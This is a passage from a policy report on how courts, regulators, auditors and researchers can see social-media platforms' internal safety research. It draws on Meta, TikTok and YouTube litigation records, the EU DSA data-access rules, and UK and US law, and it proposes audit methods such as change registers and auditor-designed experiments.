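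Meta spokeswoman Liza Crenshaw said the company had done other research on the subject, which led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers. She added that Meta researchers had met two of the academics named in the 2018 proposal. These are real steps, but a survey of users cannot show whether autoplay is to blame, so it cannot replace an audit of features.

### Project Mercury

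In late 2019, the company's researchers designed an experiment, codenamed Project Mercury, that could have tested for a causal effect. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them as usual. Nielsen, a market research firm, would take part, and the team would combine surveys with data from the apps and participants' phones.

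Random assignment matters because unhappy people may use Facebook more, so simply comparing heavy and light users can mislead. The researchers considered their design much better than those of earlier outside studies.

In September 2020, an internal presentation reported that people in an initial pilot who stopped using Facebook for a week had "lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison". The quoted sentence does not include the size of these effects.

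Meta then stopped the project, explaining internally that "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. Nick Clegg, who led the company's global affairs, questioned whether that could explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another warned that if bad results leaked, people would compare Meta to tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about cigarettes.

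Stone gave Meta's fullest defence in posts that LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes. Stone wrote that the study had found an improvement only among people who already thought Facebook was bad for them. According to the posts, Meta had designed the study to overcome such expectation effects, ran the pilot to test its methods, and ended the study because they did not work.

This objection is serious because people know when they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. A drug trial can use a placebo to hide who receives the treatment, but this study could not. The objection makes the result uncertain, but it does not show that the true effect was zero. Results for participants who did not expect to feel better would help settle the question. Meta could have published the pilot with a warning about its limits.

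Stone also said that public studies had found the same effect. If so, outsiders already had comparable evidence about well-being, and the court files mainly added that Meta had its own result and chose to stop the research. If a company abandons studies after worrying pilots and completes the others, its published research will be misleadingly reassuring, even if every paper is sound.

The districts accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked in two written questions whether Facebook could determine if greater use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. The company answered "No" to both. The pilot measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook, and the passage the districts quote does not single out teenage girls, so the pilot does not by itself make the answer false. But the company also had 2019 research in which young people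 blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression. The senators would have learned much more from an answer that mentioned the pilot and this research.

### TikTok's screen-time tests

The school districts' brief also describes TikTok's tests of tools to help minors manage their screen time. Weekly updates about screen time had "neutral" effects, with minors spending as long in the app and returning as often as before. In another test, TikTok encouraged minors to use its screen-time tools. It listed "stay duration", the time users spend in the app, as a "guardrail metric" and found no statistically significant change in it. A third test reduced stay duration by an amount blacked out in the public brief. TikTok's report on that test described the drop as within guidance and noted that users kept coming back.

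A guardrail metric is a figure that staff watch during an experiment to make sure a change does not accidentally harm it. Most companies use guardrail metrics, but time spent is an odd one to choose for a screen-time tool, because a tool that works should usually reduce it.

The quoted passages establish that TikTok tracked engagement and was comfortable with a limited fall, but they do not prove the districts' broader conclusion that TikTok judged safety features by "a single yardstick", engagement. The words "within guidance" suggest that someone had decided how far a safety tool could reduce viewing time. The full experiment reports would show whether TikTok had ever rejected a tool for reducing it too much.

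Users could see the tools but not the test results. TikTok did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the brief, and Duffy reports that the companies called the released documents misleading.

The court files on YouTube include an internal discussion in which staff suggested that underage users' accounts had been producing content for an average of 938 days, over two and a half years, before YouTube detected them. José Castañeda, a YouTube spokesman, called this "a cherry-picked view of a much larger safety framework" and said that YouTube acts on every underage account it finds. The average can include only accounts that YouTube eventually found, so it doesn't show how many others remained.

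### Instagram's figures on teenagers

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to work on safety. In October 2021 he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that 51% of Instagram users reported a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days, and he asked for more money and attention for the problem. According to the districts, Zuckerberg did not reply.

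That figure and the tiny prevalence rates that Meta publishes can both be true. Suppose someone sees 250 posts a day and 0.05% of all posts are harmful. If harmful posts appear independently of one another, the chance of seeing at least one in a week is 1 − 0.9995^1750, or about 58%. A survey can also count experiences with posts that break no rules, such as feeling inferior to the people in photos.

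In August 2026 Béjar was the first witness when four of the 29 states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. He testified that engineers had very good ideas for showing young people less content about eating disorders, but that review "whittled down" each idea to "a little pebble that didn't make a difference". *'Harvest their data and hide the truth from the public'* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) also reports that Paul Schmidt, a lawyer for Meta, argued in reply that much of the case came down to critics saying they would have tried to improve safety "a little differently". Béjar had worked at Meta, but left before it introduced its current protections for teenagers. Records of the original proposals and the versions Meta launched would be better evidence than either account.

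A week later, the states produced records of how one set of findings reached executives. In July 2023, Instagram's well-being team was preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. The team had found that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reported from the trial that company lawyers then began removing these figures. The lawyers also changed a sentence saying that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it.

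In a team chat about the edits, Meagan Palatino guessed that the lawyers did not want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. Palatino also pasted in an instruction from an in-house lawyer to get the slides "buttoned up so there's no litigation exposure risk" for Eulenstein or Mosseri. The instruction is much stronger evidence of why the lawyers made the edits.

Mosseri testified that the chat was "all news to me" and denied ever encouraging staff to bring him less information. He said legal review was there to make sure executives had the best information possible. Francesco Fogu, a design director who took part in the chat, said the team made sure anything cut from the start of the presentation appeared later. Fogu added that the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a package of default protections that Instagram launched in 2024. If Fogu is right, the edits may have changed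 the emphasis more than the decision. The final slides and a record of what the team said at the meeting would show how much Mosseri learned.

A lawyer for the states said the 1.5 and 2.5 figures had never been public before that day. They are ratios, so they do not measure how often teenagers saw such content. They also do not prove that the ranking was at fault, because teenagers may follow different accounts or search for different things. They would still be a good reason to investigate it.

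### How legal privilege can hide a review

The jury nearly didn't see the full chat. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. The rule is useful because a company that wants to obey the law must be able to describe its problems frankly to a lawyer. But privilege does not cover ordinary business advice just because a lawyer gives it, and facts do not become secret when someone tells them to a lawyer.

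Safety research often contains both legal advice and other comments from lawyers. A lawyer might warn that a feature breaks a child privacy law, which is legal advice, and also suggest a more cheerful title for a slide, which may not be. The company first decides what to withhold and gives the other side a list of those items. The other side's lawyers must then challenge those decisions without having read the text, and a judge may have to settle the dispute line by line.

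A magistrate judge had accepted Meta's claim that parts of the July 2023 chat were privileged. Gonzalez Rogers overruled that decision mid-trial, finding that Meta had redacted business advice. Meta's lawyer objected strongly. The states received the full text and showed it to the jury on the same day, more than three years after the team wrote it.

Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits* reported that, shortly before the trial, a judge ordered Meta to disclose which employees had edited or viewed dozens of exhibits. Such data can help establish whether an executive opened a report. In September a judge ordered Meta to reconsider its privilege claims on 300 documents. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reported that the plaintiffs had alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv",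 the usual abbreviation for privileged material. The hats may have been a joke, and an order to reconsider privilege claims is not a finding that Meta acted improperly.

Lawyers can also affect research before there are any findings to withhold. In 2023 Meta's researchers began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year, but only after senior leaders had resolved what an internal document called a "legal escalation". One employee did not want a catchy acronym because it would make the study sound more interesting "when/if it leaks". In the 2023 chat, a colleague of Palatino's said the edits were meant to avoid another leak like Haugen's, which lends some support to the argument that disclosure discourages research.

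Courts can also keep records from the public by sealing documents that contain business secrets at a company's request. In June Gonzalez Rogers found many such requests in the states' case too broad and refused them. A settlement can end a case before witnesses have to explain the documents. According to Motley Rice, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, all the companies settled with Breathitt County in Kentucky, which was due to bring the first school district trial, in May 2026. The Oakland trial also ended in a settlement, worth $17.1 billion, reported in Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The trial therefore produced no verdict on what the 2023 edits meant.

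### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

Two earlier trials reached verdicts. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M. sued Meta and YouTube over harm to her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps and failing to warn of the dangers, and on 25 March 2026 it awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% from Meta and 30% from YouTube. It also found that both had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026), an article on the news site MyNewsLA.

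In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported, and both companies have appealed. YouTube had argued that there was too little evidence that it believed its service was harming young people and consciously disregarded the harm.

The jury also heard that experts hired by Meta agreed that beauty filters, which alter a person's appearance, contributed to body-image problems among girls. Zuckerberg called removing the filters "paternalistic" and testified that Meta let people use them but chose not to recommend them, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*. Instagram users could find the filters without being able to see the advice Meta had received about them.

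New Mexico sued Meta for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram. On 24 March a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In August a judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance through features such as endless scrolling and content recommendations, and ordered it to pay another $567 million for prevention and treatment. Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). In October a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion in a separate case about privacy and content moderation, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

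These verdicts carry more weight than a brief, because the companies could question witnesses and present their own evidence. But a verdict on liability does not certify each document the jury saw. The Los Angeles case concerned one woman. Many of the documents that the states later used in Oakland, including the 2023 chat, were not evidence in either trial.

### What an outside study or a statutory audit could have found

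Most of these events happened before the first DSA audits, and the court files come from American cases. We can still ask what each method would reveal if something similar happened today.

| Episode | Study of outputs or users | Statutory audit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed audit of features | Could test the features, but would not reveal the proposal | Could find it by asking for rejected proposals |
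| Project Mercury | Could repeat the experiment, but would not reveal Meta's decision | Could find it by asking for unfinished research |
| TikTok's screen-time tests | Could observe the tools and survey users about them | Could obtain the results and the limit on lost viewing time |
| YouTube's underage accounts | Could find examples, but not the average delay | Could calculate the delay from account records |
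| Instagram's exposure figures | Could estimate them with a large panel of teenagers | Could calculate them from Meta's data |

The exposure figures show how much work internal data can save. Suppose that 0.02% of adults' views and 0.05% of teenagers' views were of eating-disorder content. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, outside researchers would need about 61,000 independent, labelled views from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need many teenagers willing to share their feeds, while Meta's staff could make the comparison by querying a database.

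Outsiders could easily have made other findings themselves. One internal Instagram document, shown in Oakland, reported that only 33% of teenagers knew about the "Take a Break" tool and 44% about "Quiet Time", which a pollster could also have found. A 2023 document stated that letting users opt in to such tools had been "ineffective" at reducing problematic use. To check that conclusion, a researcher would need to compare teenagers' behaviour with and without the tools.

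A statutory auditor could ask for that comparison, but a right to records helps only if the auditor requests the relevant ones. An auditor who requested the final presentation for Mosseri would receive the lawyers' version. To see what had changed, the auditor would also need the earlier drafts and the data behind them, and Meta might claim privilege over some of those. A request limited to completed studies would miss Project Mercury.

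An external audit would at least be quicker. Five years passed between the Project Mercury pilot and the brief that made it public, and more than seven between Facebook researchers' proposal to audit features and its disclosure.

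## Who has a legal right to see internal records

Lawsuits and leaks exposed Meta's records years after staff wrote them. Some outsiders have a legal right to see such records much sooner, but how much they can see depends on who they are and what kind of record they want.

| Record | European Commission | Statutory auditor | Vetted researcher | Researcher using the public-data route | Ofcom (UK regulator) | Party to a US lawsuit |
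|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exposure data (what each user saw) | Yes | Yes | On approval | No | Yes | If relevant |
| Experiment results | Yes | Yes | On approval | No | Yes | If relevant |
| Moderation settings | Yes | Yes | On approval | No | Yes | If relevant |
| Internal risk documents | Yes | Yes | Untested | Published reports only | Yes, unless privileged | If relevant and not privileged |
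| Staff testimony | Voluntary interviews; explanations during inspections | Answers to an auditor's questions | No | No | Compulsory interviews | Under oath |

The Commission, the auditor and Ofcom can use these rights only to check compliance with the law.

### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission usually begins with a request for information under Article 67 of the DSA. It can either ask or adopt a decision that obliges the company to answer by a deadline. A company that ignores such a decision, or gives a misleading answer to either kind of request, risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The Commission can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

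The largest platforms must also explain their algorithms to regulators, as Peers notes. Article 40(3) requires the explanation to cover testing as well as design, so the Commission can ask what an A/B experiment found and what the company did next. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms, bring in outside experts, and require a company to keep documents.

The European Commission used several of its powers under the Digital Services Act on X in January 2025. It asked for internal documents about the recommender system and recent changes to it, and for access to some of X's commercial APIs. It also ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of that year. Similar records from Facebook would have helped the academics who studied its feed in 2020 work out when the feed changed.

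Under Article 69 the Commission can inspect a company's premises, copy records and ask staff to explain them. It can also interview people outside an inspection, but only if they agree. An engineer can therefore decline such an interview about a rejected safety proposal, while a subpoena from an American court is harder to refuse.

Legal privilege may protect fewer internal records in European Commission investigations than in California. In Akzo Nobel (2010), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that in the Commission's competition investigations, privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. If the courts apply the same rule to the DSA, the Commission could read an in-house lawyer's instruction to edit a safety presentation without first having to argue over whether the instruction was legal advice.

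The public sees little of this material because the Commission must protect business secrets. Even its decision against X reached many readers through Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, who released it and called it a "secret censorship ruling". Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* points out that the DSA in fact requires the Commission to publish such decisions.

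### How a researcher applies for non-public data

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), on vetted researchers' access under Article 40(4), took effect in October 2025. A university team might, for example, want to know whether the hypothetical video app's new watch-time weight led the app to show teenagers longer runs of sad videos.

According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, each researcher applying for data access must first show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. They must also disclose who funds the work and promise to publish their results free of charge. These conditions exclude most journalists and commercial auditors.

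The law does not require researchers to be based in the EU. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that their study must, however, concern systemic risks in the EU. Studies of harm to minors' mental health qualify, as do tests of whether a mitigation works.

Next, the team has to describe the data it wants and show that it needs them. If it could get the same data elsewhere, it must explain why that source is inadequate, for example because its data are unreliable. But outsiders often do not know what data a company records. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this a "data standoff" and concludes that the delegated act has not resolved it.

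Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help researchers request it, including data related to the risks and mitigations in their own assessments. A catalogue does not have to be complete, and researchers may request data it leaves out. Katrin Weller, of the German social science institute GESIS, described the existing catalogues as underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk.

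Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. They can apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters makes the decision. For most of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. The deciding regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the date for access and the security conditions, and it publishes a summary.

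### When the platform objects

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. The DSA allows this only if the platform does not have the data or if handing them over would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform must also propose an alternative.

A video app might argue that its ranking weights are a trade secret. The regulator then has to consider how likely and severe the harm from disclosure would be, and whether the planned safeguards already reduce it. The European Commission states that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but can justify stricter conditions. The app might therefore have to reveal its weights in a secure system from which researchers cannot copy them.

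The regulator rules on the objection within another 15 days. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and if the talks fail, its decision stands. The platform can also go to court at any point.

The team would wait about 33 weeks from its application if each of these steps took its full time, including 5 working days to request mediation, 20 to appoint a mediator and begin, and 40 to finish. This estimate excludes extensions, public holidays and lawsuits.

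Sensitive data will often stay in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that researchers log in to. The operator must give each researcher a separate identity, record who looks at what, and supply enough computing power for the project. The platform cannot forbid standard analytical tools unless the regulator's request allows it to. This would clearly improve on the 2020 election project, in which academics watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen.

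Researchers would still depend partly on the company. The platform extracts the data and may also run the secure environment, so an omission could be hard to notice. As one safeguard, the platform must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, including changelogs, which record what changed and when. A team measuring the watch-time weight could use a changelog to check whether another ranking change happened in the same month.

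### Whether "data" includes experiments and internal debate

The delegated act gives examples of what researchers can request. They include:

- individual users' exposure and engagement histories;
- data used to personalise recommendations;
- "data related to the testing of new features prior to their deployment", including A/B test results;
- data on moderation systems and processes, including changelogs and archives of moderated content.

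So the team has a good case for access to data from the experiment that preceded the new weight. Its case is a little weaker for an experiment that switched off an older mitigation, because that would not be a test of a new feature before deployment. But such tests are only an example of the data researchers can request, and Article 40(4) expressly covers research into whether mitigations work.

The examples do not include internal deliberations, such as a memo from the video app's staff recommending a smaller weight or a chat message from a manager rejecting it. Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this gap by interpreting the word narrowly, as predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised numbers. Many scholars in the humanities and social sciences would also count texts and other qualitative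 material.

The team could argue that it cannot judge a mitigation without knowing which alternatives the company rejected. The platform could reply that the examples in the delegated act all describe information about users, content, products or systems, not employees' conversations. It could also object that a request for "all messages about the watch-time weight" is too broad to meet the necessity test.

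An experiment report that contains both results and a recommendation would be the best document for testing the question, because it is close to the listed A/B results and a researcher can identify it precisely. Requests for drafts and chats are much less likely to succeed. A vetted researcher who knew to ask for Project Mercury's pilot results might get them, but probably not the messages in which employees argued about stopping the project.

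### The first year of applications

National regulators began assessing applications on 29 October 2025, according to a joint statement published by the Belgian regulator Medienrat (2025). By May 2026, 49 researchers had used the mechanism, mostly to seek information on illegal content, advertising transparency and AI risks (MLex's *Researchers' data access discussed with big tech at European Commission meeting* (2026)).

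The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting on 19 May at which officials and platforms prepared for the first data access requests. No platform had yet received one. In mid-September, Weller said that regulators had not approved any applications. Vetted researchers had therefore received no non-public data through this route almost eleven months after it opened. An application filed on the first day should have had an answer by about the end of February, unless the regulator extended the deadline.

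Weller's account suggests why approval takes so long. Regulators examine applications very closely and ask researchers several rounds of questions before considering approval. Applicants need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment and controls that meet international security standards. A team that wants to compare three platforms has to submit three applications.

Some of this caution is reasonable, because the first approvals will set precedents and a leak of teenagers' viewing histories would do serious harm. While the rules were being drafted, platforms argued that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly. Bruns notes that the same companies regularly sell such data.

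The number of formal refusals is unclear. The DSA 40 Collaboratory, a project at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, tracks applications under Article 40 and has found that many failed or are still under review. The few successful applications it recorded must have come through the separate route for public data, since nobody had succeeded under Article 40(4).

### Public data, and the cases against X, Meta and TikTok

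Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts and their view counts. Researchers apply directly to the company, and non-profit groups qualify even if they are not research organisations. The data can improve the sampling in an outside study, but it does not include the company's internal experiments or risk reviews.

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, partly over researchers' access to data. It found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping, and that X's application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. X had 90 working days to submit a plan to fix the problems with access and with its advertising archive. It challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

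The decision against X therefore helps researchers who want to scrape public posts. It does not settle what "data" means under Article 40(4), or whether a platform may withhold the results of its experiments.

In October 2025 the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. It said Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have set up burdensome procedures and tools that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Such data can make a platform look safer than it is.

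Part of the case against Meta ended on 30 November 2026 with a settlement over its reporting and complaint tools, but the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* does not mention researchers' access. No final decision on access is publicly known for Meta or TikTok, so researchers cannot yet treat the preliminary findings as settled law.

Four days later, the Commission invited comments for an evaluation of the whole DSA. The consultation runs until 22 January 2027, and the Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists several provisions the evaluation will examine, including complaint systems and codes of conduct. The list does not mention researchers' access, but it is not exhaustive, and the Commission invites academics to respond.

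### What privacy law allows

Exposure histories are personal data, and a list of the videos someone watched can suggest their religion, sexuality or state of health. But a platform that receives a reasoned request cannot refuse it on that basis alone. The delegated act states that Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives the platform a lawful reason to share what the request specifies.

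Researchers need a legal basis of their own, such as a task in the public interest, and must show that they have assessed the risks to users. The regulator can consult the data protection authorities before deciding how to provide access. For the study of sad videos, it might approve access to records from the months around the ranking change, with names removed and only in a secure environment.

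The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has not yet issued the more detailed guidance many people had hoped for. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 17 September, has no section on Article 40. In its report on the public consultation, EDPB (2026) acknowledges that respondents noticed the gap and says it will cover Article 40 separately. Until then, regulators have to work out the details case by case.

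The guidelines still affect which records exist. They advise platforms not to permanently store a user's age or age range learned from an age check if their only justification is the DSA's duty to protect minors. This protects privacy, but anyone comparing what teenagers and adults see needs to know which users are teenagers. After the consultation, the board accepted that another law or legal basis may justify keeping the information.

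A platform should not keep profiling people who choose a feed that is not based on profiling, so researchers may find less data about those users. But the guidelines say that a company which identifies systemic risks will probably also have to do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. That would create another internal risk document, which privacy regulators can demand.

### The United Kingdom

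Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require a platform to hand over information, including records of its risk assessments. It can also require the company to run a test and let Ofcom watch remotely as the algorithm responds. If Ofcom suspects a breach, it can summon employees to an interview, a stronger power over witnesses than the Commission has. Companies risk fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and people who knowingly give Ofcom false information can be prosecuted.

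Ofcom can also commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom it appoints or approves. The platform pays for the report and must help the expert. This resembles a statutory audit under the DSA, except that the regulator controls who the expert is and sets the questions. Ofcom could ask the expert to examine a single ranking change, rather than the whole list of legal duties that an EU auditor must cover every year.

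Researchers have far weaker rights. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government set up a system for access to online safety data, but the government has yet to build one. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) lists unresolved questions about the system's governance, funding and technical design. Boutopoulou helped write a report on the subject for a taskforce of researchers, regulators and others. For now, British researchers mostly have to use scraping and donated data, although they can also apply for data under the DSA if they study risks in the EU.

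### The United States

No general federal law gives American researchers a right to see platforms' internal data. The bipartisan Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create such a right. Senators have reintroduced the bill, but Congress has not passed it.

Government bodies can demand records for particular purposes. Congress can issue subpoenas, and state attorneys general can investigate suspected violations of consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In December 2020 it sent such orders to nine social media and video companies, asking about their algorithms, among other things. Its September 2024 report mostly described the companies' practices in general terms.

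US constitutional law makes it harder to copy the European approach. California passed a law requiring online services to assess, among other things, whether their design could expose children to harmful content. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking that requirement, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by compelling companies to give opinions on controversial speech. The ruling does not stop companies from reviewing such risks voluntarily or courts from ordering disclosure of existing reviews.

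Private lawsuits therefore fill much of the role that regulators have in Europe. They can obtain drafts, chats and sworn testimony that a vetted researcher probably cannot, but only if somebody has a legal claim. They are less useful for checking what happens afterwards. In its August 2026 settlement, Meta agreed to introduce default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. A researcher could survey teenagers or ask them to donate their data, but has no general right to see Meta's own comparison of teenagers' behaviour before and after the change.

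## Ways to let outsiders check internal review

A right to see records is of little use if nobody made any, or if outsiders cannot tell that some are missing. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 had unusually broad access but still could not tell when Meta made its emergency changes to the feed. Companies, regulators and courts could close such gaps in several ways, each with drawbacks.

### A dated register of ranking changes

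The simplest way to let outsiders check internal review is a register in which the company enters every ranking change and experiment on the day it starts. The entry for the hypothetical watch-time change might list the product (the main feed), the countries, the share of users (5% from 3 March, everyone from 2 April), the purpose, and the safety metrics staff tracked. Researchers whose sock-puppet accounts saw more sad videos in April would then have a likely cause to investigate, but they would not learn whether the company had reviewed the change well.

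Much of this information already exists. Pinterest's prevalence charts, for example, include a history of launches. The extra work is mainly to describe each change so that an outsider can understand it.

Companies can reasonably object that competitors would see what they are testing and that spammers would learn which filter had just changed. A register could therefore have a public version that gives dates, products, countries and shares of users, and a confidential version for the auditor or regulator that adds the weights and filter rules. The company could also delay publishing entries about spam defences by some months.

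A company might leave changes it considers routine out of the register. An auditor can look for omissions by comparing the register with the deployment log, which automatically records when new code or settings go live. A company might also rewrite an entry after something goes wrong. To make this detectable, it can publish a cryptographic hash of each confidential entry on the day it is written. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text, and changing one word produces a completely different string. If the company adds random characters to the entry before hashing it, the hash reveals practically nothing about its contents. An auditor who later receives the entry can check that nobody has altered it, but not that it was accurate to begin with.

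### Rejected proposals and the people who made them

A register of launches would not include Project Mercury or a safety measure that executives turned down. To find those, an auditor needs the records of each decision, and the company would have to keep records of rejected measures for as long as those of adopted ones. For the watch-time change, the auditor could use them to check whether the manager had seen the results for the smaller weight before choosing the larger one.

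Writing the records need not be expensive. If a company ran 30,000 reviews a year and each record took an hour, the work would occupy about 17 full-time employees. A greater problem is that staff may tailor the records to the auditor, as Instagram's staff and lawyers arguably tailored the July 2023 slides to a future court when they edited them. Software that saves every draft and the data behind it would make such edits visible. Staff could also keep legal advice in a separate document, so that a claim of privilege over the advice does not hide the results.

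Companies may respond to disclosure by doing less research, because looking for harm creates evidence for the people who sue them. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports that Meta dramatically cut back internal research and data sharing after the Haugen leak. Meta did not stop entirely, since it began following 4,000 teenagers in 2023.

Rules that cover only existing research give companies more reason to avoid studying harms. Requiring companies to measure certain harms weakens this incentive, because they can no longer protect themselves by not looking. Regulators could also count a missing measurement against a company, and keep new results confidential for a few months while staff act on them.

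Some facts are never written down, so auditors also need confidential interviews. George Volichenko, a data scientist who joined Instagram's team for teenagers' well-being in 2022, testified in Oakland that only 0.165% of teenagers, about one in 600, had switched on a prompt to take a break. An auditor could find that figure in a database. But according to Platformer, Volichenko also recalled that his manager told him not to worry about it, because the team existed "partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". Only someone who was in that conversation could report it, and the manager may remember it differently.

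For such interviews, the auditor should choose people named in the decision records, including anyone who objected, and see them without managers or company lawyers in the room. The auditor should ask everyone the same open questions. One should be "Which documents would you request if you were the auditor?", because Meta's researchers reportedly answered precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. Three one-hour interviews for each of ten launches would take 30 hours, plus preparation.

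Employees may still fear for their jobs, and in a team of five a manager can easily guess who talked. The auditor can reduce this risk by reporting themes instead of individual launches. Interviewees may also have grudges or poor memories, so the auditor should treat what they say as a lead and look for records that support or contradict it.

### Choosing a risk to test

Records and interviews show what staff knew and decided, but auditors have to test the system to find out whether staff were right. A term such as "harm to mental well-being" is too vague to test. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes a four-step audit that turns such a risk into specific scenarios.

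1. **Plan.** The auditor studies the platform and decides who should take part, such as developers, researchers, lawyers and representatives of the people affected.
2. **Define scenarios.** Each scenario names the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider impact. One of their examples concerns young adults in a personal crisis whose timeline shows them too much content about self-harm, which could worsen mental health problems in their age group. One risk can produce many scenarios, so the auditor has to rank them and choose.
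3. **Measure.** The auditor devises several possible tests, from reading code to surveying users, and picks the best for the scenario.
4. **Evaluate.** The auditor analyses the results, recommends mitigations and writes a report that would let someone else repeat the work.

Naming the part of the platform matters because companies run many recommender systems. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six features on YouTube that recommend content, including the homepage, search and autoplay, each with its own team and objectives. Finding no problems on the homepage would therefore reveal little about autoplay.

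An auditor who repeated the same scenario every year could see whether a mitigation had worked, and could compare platforms. This would improve on the first DSA audits, in which companies often supplied their own definitions. Meßmer and Degeling warned before those audits began that vague rules would encourage "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. Their scenario-based method covers only the chosen scenarios, so a company that influences the choice can steer the auditor away from its worst problem. Affected users can suggest scenarios, but they may not know about harms that only internal data reveal.

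In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors with access to a model's inner workings can search for failures more efficiently and explain them better than auditors who can only query it. They say auditors should also have "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, data, details of how the developer built and deployed the model, and the results of internal tests. With this information, auditors can judge the developer's methods and know where to look for problems.

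The argument is about AI systems in general, but it applies well to a ranking model. An auditor could study every number inside the video app's watch-time model without learning that staff had tested a gentler setting. The proposed access would expose more trade secrets, so Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards.

### Experiments that the auditor designs

An auditor can design an experiment for the company's engineers to run, specifying the change, the users, the duration and the measures. For the video app, the auditor could ask them to restore the old watch-time weight for a random 1% of users for four weeks, then compare how often those users and other users see long runs of sad videos. This would isolate the effect of the weight, which sock puppets cannot do.

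If the new weight increases viewing time by 1%, removing it for 1% of users reduces total viewing time by only about 0.01% during those weeks. The risk to users depends on the test. Restoring an older weight removes a suspected cause of harm, but switching off a filter for self-harm content would endanger people. For such a filter, the auditor should use results the company already has or test a stronger version against the current one.

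The company could spoil the comparison by changing something else during those four weeks, deliberately or not. The auditor should therefore draw the random groups, receive pseudonymous results for each user, and check the register for other changes.

### Platform-supported audits

Imana and colleagues propose a method in which an auditor outside the company submits content and lists of users, and the platform returns noisy scores. The scores come from relevance estimators, which are models that predict how interesting a piece of content will be to a user. The auditor must already know the characteristic to compare, such as gender, and then tests for differences between the groups using a fairness measure that suits the question.

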